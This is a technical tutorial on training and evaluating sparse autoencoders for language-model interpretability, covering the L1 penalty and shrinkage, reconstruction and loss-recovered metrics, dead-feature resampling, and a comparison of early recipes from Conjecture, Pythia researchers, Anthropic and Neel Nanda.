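# Training a Sparse Autoencoder and Checking Its Features: L1-Penalised Reconstruction, Top Activating Examples and Validation

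## What a sparse autoencoder is and how an L1 penalty makes its output sparse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. The SAE approximates each list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

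The mathematics is older than language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who explained the behaviour of certain cells in the visual system as a sparse code for natural images. For language models, the usual reference point is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic that split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into thousands of features. Its recipe trains the SAE to reduce both its reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of its feature activations. Many later recipes alter or drop the penalty, but it is still the place to start because a few lines of arithmetic show both how it makes the output sparse and what it distorts.

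### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Every layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simplified model in which each layer makes two additions, one from an attention part and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes a row of neurons from the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds a combination of the results to the residual stream. An SAE can take its training data from the neurons, from the output of either part, or from the residual stream itself, and in each case one token yields one activation vector.

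Some individual neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. No short label fits such a neuron, and a researcher learns little from knowing that it is active.

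One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more properties than it has dimensions, each with its own direction, and that these directions overlap slightly. These properties are the underlying features that an SAE's learned features should match. This works only if few properties are present at once. For example, three properties could have directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. We measure how strongly each property is present by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two are present, each at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the right two properties still have the largest projections, but at half their actual strength. If all three are present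 at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every projection is 0.

A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of concepts a model can store in such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes this regime as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features.

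Small networks do behave this way. Bal repeated an experiment published by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, in which a toy network compresses synthetic inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. With 20 input features and 20 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. With 40 features, sharing depended on how rare the features were. When each feature was absent 30 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of them shared dimensions. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, none had its own dimension.

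For large language models the evidence is less direct. *Representational Capacity* treats the millions of interpretable features that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet as empirical proof of superposition, because the model has far fewer dimensions than features. But whoever builds an SAE chooses its number of features, so the count alone doesn't show that the model uses superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition a hypothesis in these models and notes that dictionary-learning methods, which include SAEs, can find interpretable features even without superposition.

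A model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict A's token perfectly but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a model with one neuron has only one direction and so cannot have superposition.

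The case for SAEs does not depend entirely on the superposition hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remark in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. But superposition is the reason an SAE is designed to have many more outputs than inputs, with nearly all of the outputs zero.

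### The network and its loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ features, where $m$ is usually several times $n$. In its basic form the SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Each row of the encoder $W_e$ is a detector: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, and the feature is active if that sum clears a threshold, which the bias $b_e$ sets. Each column of the decoder $W_d$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, in proportion to its activation. The bias $b_d$ is a fixed starting point to which the active features add. (Bricken and colleagues also subtract $b_d$ from $x$ before encoding, which changes nothing in what follows.)

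The SAE's encoder is a crude way to recover features. Recovering many hidden quantities from fewer measurements, on the assumption that most of them are zero, is a classic problem in signal processing, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Good approximate methods take many steps for each input, whereas the encoder makes a single pass. According to theoretical results in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, while step-by-step sparse optimisation can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method deliberately, because it scales to billions of training vectors and they worried that a stronger one might recover features that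 the model itself cannot access.

Training minimises, on average over activation vectors, the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. Since ReLU leaves no negative activations, the L1 norm of $f$ is the sum of its activations. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sum relative to the reconstruction error.

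### Where the zeros come from

Researchers want few features to be active, but gradient descent cannot minimise the number of active features directly. It adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a slight change in that weight, and the count gives it no slope to follow. A feature counts as one whether its activation is 0.29, 0.3 or 30, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump from inactive to active, where it is undefined. Bal adds that minimising the count exactly is NP-hard, and that the L1 norm is its classical convex substitute. The L1 norm here is the sum of the activations, which falls whenever an activation falls, so the penalty pushes each active feature towards zero with constant strength $\lambda$.

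One feature is enough to see the effect. Suppose that its direction is right, that the true strength of the underlying feature is $a$, and that the SAE is free to choose the activation $f \geq 0$. It minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the slope is already positive at $f = 0$, so zero is the best value. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best value is $f = 1.5$, which gives a total loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while reconstructing $a$ exactly with $f = 2$ gives a loss of 2. With $a = 0.4$ and the same $\lambda$, the best value is $f = 0$.

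This subtraction sets weak activations to zero, which gives the sparsity that researchers want, but it also lowers strong activations by a constant amount, a bias known as shrinkage. A penalty on the squares of the activations would not produce zeros. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f^2$ gives $f = a/(1 + \lambda)$, which is smaller than $a$ but not zero for any positive $a$, because the penalty's gradient shrinks in proportion to $f$.

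Shrinkage is easy to find in trained SAEs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained one on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged between 84 and 89 per cent of the original vectors' length. They divided the squared error by the vector's 512 dimensions, as many implementations do, so the amount subtracted from each activation becomes $\lambda$ times 512/2. Their coefficient of 0.002 therefore takes about 0.51 off every activation and sets any weaker activation to zero. Because implementations differ in this scaling, a value of $\lambda$ copied from one codebase to another can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

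The one-feature calculation predicts that shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature occurs, but in Pythia-70m the two were strongly related. When Wright and Sharkey rescaled each feature afterwards, the frequent ones grew more. It is also unclear how much of an SAE's error comes from shrinkage. In a toy setting, Bal refitted the activations while keeping the same features active, which raised the activations by 22.5 per cent and closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap. In Pythia-70m, fitting one multiplier per feature removed only about 6 per cent of the squared error. A multiplier only roughly corrects for a constant subtraction, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an SAE misses much of a real model's activations for other reasons. Later designs mostly avoid shrinkage by not penalising activation strength, or by using no penalty at all.

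With more than one feature, the penalty also favours some ways of building the same vector over others. Let $x = (3, 4)$, and give the SAE three directions of length one: the two axes, and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which points straight along $x$. The axes alone reproduce $x$ with activations 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The matching direction alone reproduces it with an activation of 5. Mixtures also work: if the matching direction has activation $t$, between 0 and 5, the axes need $3 - 0.6t$ and $4 - 0.8t$. All of these reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so the error term is the same for each. The sum of the activations is $7 - 0.4t$, which falls steadily until $t$ reaches 5 and both axes drop to zero. A penalty on the number of active features would not distinguish between the mixtures, since all three features are active in each. In general, by the triangle inequality, activations on directions of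 length one sum to at least the length of the vector they build, with equality only when every active direction points the same way as the vector.

The choice of $\lambda$ determines how strongly the L1 penalty pushes for sparsity. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on a toy network that holds 22 known underlying features in 8 dimensions. An underlying feature counts as recovered if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some decoder direction.

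| λ | Active features per input | Squared error | Underlying features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

The SAE in the first row reconstructs its inputs best but recovers the underlying features worst. Each input in this toy example contains fewer than two underlying features on average, so an SAE that uses fifteen is building the vector from pieces that mean nothing individually. Nobody has the recovery figures in the last column for a language model, and without them the first row would look like the most accurate SAE of the four.

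### When the cheapest description is the wrong one

The preference for a single matching direction can also produce misleading features. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate features reproduce their sum with activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a single activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Merging gives the lower penalty, but the merged feature is misleading if the model treats the two concepts as separate.

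If two underlying features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them, as Zhao observes, so the L1 penalty is not to blame in this extreme case. The penalty does contribute when the two sometimes occur separately. For an SAE with one feature for each concept, the penalty is 1 when either concept occurs alone and 2 when both occur. Adding a third feature for the pair lowers the penalty when both occur from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a feature for the pair even when the SAE already has one for each concept.

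Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that when an SAE has a limited number of features, one for a common pair of concepts can crowd out a rare concept, because the reduction in L1 penalty on the pair outweighs the error made when the rare concept appears. Adding features may not help, since the new ones can represent the same pair in different proportions. He suspected that this had happened in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. One of those SAEs has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text, and he interpreted these as combinations of "the" with a subject such as physics. Bricken and colleagues had considered that the L1 penalty might be responsible, but they thought such features were at least partly real, because a model that represents "the in physics" as one thing can predict the next noun more sharply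 than one that adds separate contributions from "the" and from physics.

A toy experiment gives this worry limited support. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) used four known features in two groups of two, with every input containing one from each group. SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learned the pairs, across a hundredfold range of both $\lambda$ and the learning rate. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, some SAEs found the individual features, but not reliably. This setup is unusual because it has as many possible pairs as features. With larger groups, each pair is rare compared with its individual features, and the experimenters expected merging to fade. The L1 penalty is also not the only cause of mixing. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), any SAE with too few active features per token will mix correlated features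 to improve its reconstruction.

The arithmetic so far assumes that decoder directions have length one, and training has to enforce this. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero while the same features stayed active, so $\lambda$ would no longer make the output sparse. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes the same ambiguity of scale and avoids it by normalising the decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues likewise hold every column at length one. Alternatively, the lengths can vary if the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column.

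### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The L1 penalty replaces this count during training, but researchers can still compute it afterwards.

Explained variance measures the reconstruction. Compare the SAE's total squared error with the error of a trivial guess that always answers with the average activation vector:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

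A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the trivial guess scores 0. Some papers, including *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), report the fraction on its own as a normalised error.

A small error can still fall on something that the model needs, so a further measure looks at the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and record its loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next token. They run it again with zeros in that place. Loss recovered is

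$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.2, and the loss with zeros is 4.0. Zeros raise the loss by 1.0 and the SAE raises it by 0.2, so the loss recovered is 80 per cent. Bricken and colleagues reported a similar figure, 79 per cent, for their main SAE, which has 4,096 features. An SAE with 131,072 features reached 94.5 per cent.

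This measure can greatly overstate how good an SAE is. Replacing the residual stream with zeros wrecks the whole model, because every later layer depends on it. If the loss with zeros were 13.0 in the same example, an SAE that raised the loss by the same 0.2 would score 98 per cent. Gao and colleagues met this problem with an SAE of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, but with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report the compute figure. A percentage of loss recovered means little unless the site is known, and scores from an MLP and from the residual stream are not comparable.

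Feature density is the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active. Adding up the densities of all features gives L0, so an SAE with 4,096 features and an average density of 0.5 per cent has an L0 of about 20. Bricken and colleagues found densities mostly between one token in a thousand and one in a million. They also found a separate cluster around one in ten million, which they attributed to the training process. Almost none of the features in that cluster were interpretable.

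A dead feature is one that never activates on a large sample of tokens. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90 per cent of features died when they took no countermeasures. The definition depends on the sample size, so a genuine feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead. Dead features use computation but contribute nothing, and they make an SAE's nominal size misleading.

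None of these numbers measures whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an SAE wide enough to give every activation vector its own direction. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single quantity that tracked interpretability and did not find one, so they used a combination of feature densities, reconstruction error, toy models and inspecting the features themselves.

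Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and store its activation vectors. They then train an SAE on these vectors, usually several times with different widths and values of $\lambda$. They compare the results on L0, explained variance and loss recovered, and set aside dead features and the cluster of extremely rare ones. For each remaining feature, they inspect the top activating examples, the excerpts on which it is most active, and write down what it seems to respond to. They test that description first on fresh text, to see whether the feature is active only where the description predicts, and then by changing the feature's activation inside the model to see whether the output changes as predicted. Zhao regards this causal step as the hardest, and as the one that makes a set of features evidence about how the model works.

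## The first recipes for language models, 2022 to October 2023

Researchers developed the recipe for language models in under a year, but its parts are older. The sparse coding method that Olshausen and Field published in 1996 already combined a learned set of directions with a penalty for using many of them at once. It had no encoder, so it had to solve a separate optimisation problem for each image patch to find the activations.

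In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, they learned one set of directions for the outputs of all the layers. They computed the activations with FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly changes the activations a little to reduce the error, then subtracts a constant from each and sets any negative result to zero. They interpreted a direction by looking at the 1,000 words that activated it most in a given layer.

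One direction responded to the word "left". Its top examples mixed several senses of the word at the bottom of the network, but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with human-labelled parts of speech. A classifier that used only this activation identified the verbs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. This is impressive for a single activation, but it covers only one word and a direction that the team had picked as an illustration.

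### Recovering known features from toy data

An SAE replaces FISTA's many steps with one pass through an encoder, and it was not obvious that such a crude method would find the right directions. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* at Conjecture, an AI safety company, which tested this on artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each data vector from about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

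Because they knew the true directions, they could measure recovery directly. For each true direction $g_j$, they found the decoder column $d_i$ with the highest cosine similarity, and then averaged these maxima over all $G$ true directions:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \max_i \cos(d_i, g_j).$$

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. If there were two true directions, and their closest decoder columns had similarities of 1.0 and 0.6, the score would be 0.8. Decoder columns that are not the closest match to any true direction don't affect the score, so an SAE can reach 1 even with thousands of useless extra features.

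The Conjecture team's SAE recovered nearly all the true directions in the data, with $\lambda$ anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.3 and with one to eight times as many features as the data contained. The team had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. Wider SAEs needed a larger $\lambda$, at least partly because the team's loss function divided the L1 term by the number of features, so doubling the width halved the penalty on each activation. Sharkey later called this division a mistake.

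Nobody can compute MMCS against a language model's true features, because they are unknown, so the team looked for substitutes. On the toy data, dead features appeared once the SAE was too wide or $\lambda$ too high, and the two parts of the loss stayed nearly flat over the range of $\lambda$ that worked. Two SAEs of different widths should also agree if both have found the true features. This last signal was unreliable even on toy data, since agreement seems to have peaked for SAEs with half the true number of features, perhaps because a small SAE learns the most common features first.

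None of these signals behaved the same way on the MLP of a six-layer model with 31 million parameters. Even the widest SAEs had no dead features, and SAEs of different widths mostly learned different features. The team took the lack of dead features as very weak evidence that the model held more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because readers took it too seriously, and he strongly suspected the SAEs had needed more training.

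*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from early 2023, uses a much smaller model, whose residual stream has only 16 dimensions. It also contains an early list of SAE features labelled from their top activating examples. The random sample of 31 features includes ones for Greek letters, units of time or distance, and the 9 in dates that begin with 19. Six are labelled as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. Other labels combine things with no evident connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

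### Residual streams in Pythia, September 2023

Sharkey also supervised the first larger study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two open models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-410M with 24. They worked mainly on the residual stream, where each activation vector has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their SAEs had between half and eight times as many features as the vector has numbers.

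Their SAE has a bias only in the encoder, and its weights are tied, meaning the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret for each feature. It did not hurt results on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLPs.

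They ran each model over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and stored 5 to 50 million activation vectors as training data. They typically trained for one to three passes over these vectors, using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. A run took less than an hour on one GPU. The main residual-stream experiments used $\lambda$ = 0.00086, and an experiment on MLPs used 0.00032. When they varied $\lambda$, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, and the curve had no kink to suggest a natural value.

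Cunningham and colleagues' main result is a comparison of automated interpretability scores, which measure how well one language model can predict a feature's activations from another model's description of that feature. They scored 150 directions from each of several methods. SAE features scored higher than the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions, and the components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead was clear in the early layers, but by layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features may be harder to describe from the text that activates them. SAEs with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as wide ones, so the score doesn't help in choosing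 a width.

Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity substantially, from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

When the team applied the recipe to MLPs, they got dead features and had no remedy for them. In an SAE with twice as many features as the MLP has neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score. That left fewer live features than neurons, which defeats the purpose of a wide SAE. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive.

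### The Anthropic run: collecting the data

The recipe that Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023 was designed for an MLP from the start, and much of it deals with dead features. Their model has a single layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP of 512 neurons. A model that small probably has fewer underlying features to find. Because no later layers follow the MLP, a feature's effect on the output is also close to linear.

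The first step is to build a dataset by running the model on 40 million contexts, or stretches of text, from the Pile and recording the 512 neuron values after the ReLU. Keeping 250 tokens from each context gives 10 billion activation vectors, which take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number. The vectors are shuffled, and training draws batches of 8,192 for one million steps without reusing any, so it uses about 8.2 billion of them.

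Shuffling mixes many contexts into each batch. Bricken and colleagues list redundant data, from repeated passes or too many tokens per context, among the causes of dead features. They wanted so much data because features looked "sharper" to them after longer training, and because rare features need it. A feature active on one token in a million occurs about 8,200 times in 8.2 billion tokens, but only about ten times in the 10 million tokens of a typical Pythia run.

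### Architecture and one training step

Their main SAE has 4,096 features, eight for each neuron, and the widest has 131,072. Both start from the default random weights of the software library PyTorch. One training step looks like this:

```
f     = ReLU(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e)
x_hat = W_d f + b_d
loss  = mean over the batch of:
          mean_j (x_j - x_hat_j)^2  +  lambda * sum_i f_i

compute the gradients
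for each column d of W_d, with gradient g:
    g = g - (g . d) d
take an Adam step
rescale each column of W_d to length 1
```

The SAE subtracts the bias $b_d$ before encoding and adds it back after decoding. This bias starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Bricken and colleagues added the subtraction because, on toy problems with a constant offset, SAEs failed without it. The subtraction doesn't change the set of functions that the SAE can compute, since $W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$ equals $W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$, and the encoder bias could absorb the $-W_e b_d$ term. Any benefit must therefore come from a better starting point or an easier path for gradient descent.

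The encoder and decoder are untied, unlike those of Cunningham and colleagues, which helps the encoder tell apart features with similar directions. Let two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that only the first is present, at strength 1. A tied encoder gives 1 for the first feature and a false reading of 0.6 for the second. A bias of −0.6 would remove the false reading, but would also subtract 0.6 from the second feature's reading when it is present. An untied encoder can instead use the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which give 1 and 0 when only the first feature is present, and 0 and 1 when only the second is. These rows point further apart than the feature directions. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained SAEs, where features with similar decoder columns had encoder rows that tilted away from each other.

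*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a member of the Pythia team, contrasts the two recipes, and its author defends tied weights in the discussion below it. With tied weights, subtracting a feature's contribution from the activation vector brings that feature's activation to exactly zero. With untied weights it generally does not, which makes an experiment that removes a feature harder to interpret. The author thought the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to show which choice was better.

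The decoder columns are rescaled to length one after each step, because otherwise training could reduce the L1 penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the feature activations. Before Adam uses the gradient, the line `g = g - (g . d) d` removes the part parallel to the column. Without this correction, the running averages of past gradients that Adam uses to set the size of each step would include a push to lengthen the columns, which the rescaling then undoes. The correction gave "a small but real reduction in total loss". The rescaling is still necessary because even a step at right angles to a column makes it slightly longer.

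Bricken and colleagues published no full ablation, meaning a set of runs that each leave out one component, so readers could not tell from the paper how much each change mattered. They had made the changes at different times, and the changes can interact. They supported each one with only intuition and anecdotal evidence.

### Why λ cannot be copied between papers

The training step above averages the squared error over 512 numbers, as in Wright and Sharkey's SAEs, so the penalty lowers each activation by $256\lambda$. In the main run, where $\lambda$ = 0.004, that is about 1.02. If the error were summed instead, the same $\lambda$ would lower each activation by only 0.002, and $\lambda$ would have to be 0.004 × 512, or about 2.05, to have the same effect.

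The published formulas don't reliably show which version a team used. Bricken and colleagues write the error as a sum in their equation and state only in a note underneath that it is a mean. Cunningham and colleagues also print a sum. Their $\lambda$ of 0.00086 subtracts 0.0004 from each activation if their code follows the equation, but 0.22 if the code averages the error over 512 numbers. The Conjecture team used another variant, which divides by the number of features.

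The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the length of the activation vectors, so a value that works on one set of activations may not work on another, even with identical code. If every vector doubles in length, the squared errors quadruple but the feature activations only double, so $\lambda$ must double to keep the balance. Vectors from different layers, or from an MLP and a residual stream, can differ in length by much more than a factor of two. Trying several values and comparing the resulting L0 and loss recovered is safer than reusing a $\lambda$ from another setup.

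### Resampling dead features

A dead feature cannot recover by itself. Where its activation is zero, the ReLU has zero slope, so the encoder weights get no gradient. The gradient of the decoder column is proportional to the activation, so it is zero too. Bricken and colleagues therefore restart dead features during training, a procedure they call resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not been active in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens.
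2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw a vector with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the feature's new decoder column.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the living features' encoder rows, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero.
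6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new features where the SAE's loss is highest. A vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to seed a feature. The short encoder row keeps the new feature's activation low at first, so it disturbs the other features less. Without the reset in the last step, Adam would keep using gradient averages from the old weights.

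Resampling worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights, but the loss jumps at each resampling, and resampling too often makes training diverge. The last resampling comes a tenth of the way through the run, so features that die later stay dead. Bricken and colleagues also found that the number of dead features depends on the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and optimiser, and that lower learning rates gave better results if training was long enough.

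### Density histograms

Counting dead features misses those that are almost dead, so Bricken and colleagues also plotted each SAE's feature densities as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. In one run, the histogram has two peaks, near one token in 100,000 and near one in ten million. Almost all the features around the higher-density peak are interpretable. The lower-density peak is the cluster of extremely rare features described earlier, which they call the ultralow-density cluster.

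When comparing two versions of the recipe, they looked at how many features were in the denser group and how rare the rarest of them were. The histogram is easy to make, and in their experience it roughly tracked how good an SAE looked on inspection. As SAEs got wider, rarer features kept appearing in the denser group, which suggests that even the widest SAE missed some of this small model's features.

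In runs with many features and a large $\lambda$, the two groups overlap, and density alone cannot separate them. The feature's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column help to tell them apart. For a working feature the dot product is close to 1, because adding one unit of the feature to the activation vector should raise its activation by about one. In the ultralow-density cluster the dot products are spread widely around zero, so these features do not detect the directions they add to the reconstruction. Longer training also turned more of the cluster into fully dead features.

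### What the run produced

In the main SAE, 168 of the 4,096 features were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 were in the ultralow-density group, active on fewer than one token in a million. That left 3,636 features to study. In a blind test, the typical one was far easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

Bricken and colleagues report loss recovered of 79 per cent for this SAE and 94.5 per cent for the widest one at the same $\lambda$. They think these figures are overestimates, because the baseline is a model with no MLP, which is a very weak standard of comparison. In informal experiments, for which they give no data, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages.

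Extra width also changes which features appear. With 512 features, the SAE has one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it has three, which respond mainly to letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text, respectively. With 16,384 there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and argue that it makes the "correct" number of features less important than it seems, since a narrow SAE can still give a coarse summary.

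However, wider SAEs have more weights to train. The MLP has about 131,000 weights, the main SAE has 4.2 million, and the widest has 134 million. For an MLP of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 features per neuron would need 20 billion weights, and the team thought that training it might take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on an openly available one-layer model. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, released two trained SAEs and his code. Training took about 12 hours on a single GPU. His setup differs from the earlier ones in several ways:

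| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of vectors | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers | MLP, 512 neurons | MLP, 2,048 neurons |
| Number of features | ½ to 8 times the vector's length | 512 to 131,072 | 16,384 |
| Training vectors | 5 to 50 million | 8.2 billion | 2 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied | Untied |
| Dead features | No treatment | Restarted from badly reconstructed vectors | Restarted with random weights |
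| Main λ | 0.00086 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Nanda's results supported the main finding. Of the first eight features he inspected outside the rare cluster, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case and one for phrases like "and I". The SAE recovered 92 per cent of the loss. He also reports that replacing the MLP's activations with their average, the same for every token, recovers 25 per cent. Measured from that baseline, the SAE recovers (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 89 per cent.

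He also found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its decoder column was only 0.5, which is further evidence against tied weights. His explanation is that the decoder represents a feature, while the encoder has to detect it despite interference from neighbouring features. On this account, the two directions are the same only if all features are perpendicular.

He ran into two problems that others are likely to meet. Almost all the features in his first few SAEs were dead because $\lambda$ was too high. He also removed the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder column but forgot to rescale the columns, so their lengths drifted, and he warns that this may have affected his other results. He lacked the storage for a full dataset, so he kept a buffer of vectors from 1.5 million short texts, shuffled it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty.

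Nanda found no dead features, but about 60 per cent of his features formed a separate group with densities below one in 10,000. Anthropic's rare cluster held 7 per cent, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because Nanda's cutoff is a hundred times higher than the one in a million that Bricken and colleagues used. By the end of training, most of his rare features were active on at least one token in about 32,000, well above Bricken and colleagues' cutoff. Still, they were clearly separate from the rest, and he could not interpret them. Removing them all lowered the loss recovered by only one percentage point.

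Nearly all the rare features had the same encoder direction, although their decoder columns had little in common. On one input, 95 per cent of the rare features were active. A second SAE, trained with a different random seed, learned almost the same direction, so Nanda suspected that the direction reflected something real in the language model. When he forced the features to be perpendicular to it, a new cluster of rare features formed around another direction.

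A commenter on his post proposed a more mundane explanation, that these features were dying and shared a direction because it was the one that best kept them inactive. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later supported this with experiments on larger models. The rare features put almost all their encoder weight on neurons that are only weakly active on any text. Once the SAE has subtracted $b_d$, each of these neurons contributes a nearly constant non-zero value, so weights of the right sign on them act as an additional negative bias. The L1 penalty keeps reducing the activation of a feature that has not yet learned a useful direction, partly by changing these weights.

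On this account, the shared direction is a by-product of the penalty and of the bias subtraction that was meant to help training. It recurs across seeds because every run uses the same data and recipe, so agreement between two runs is weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

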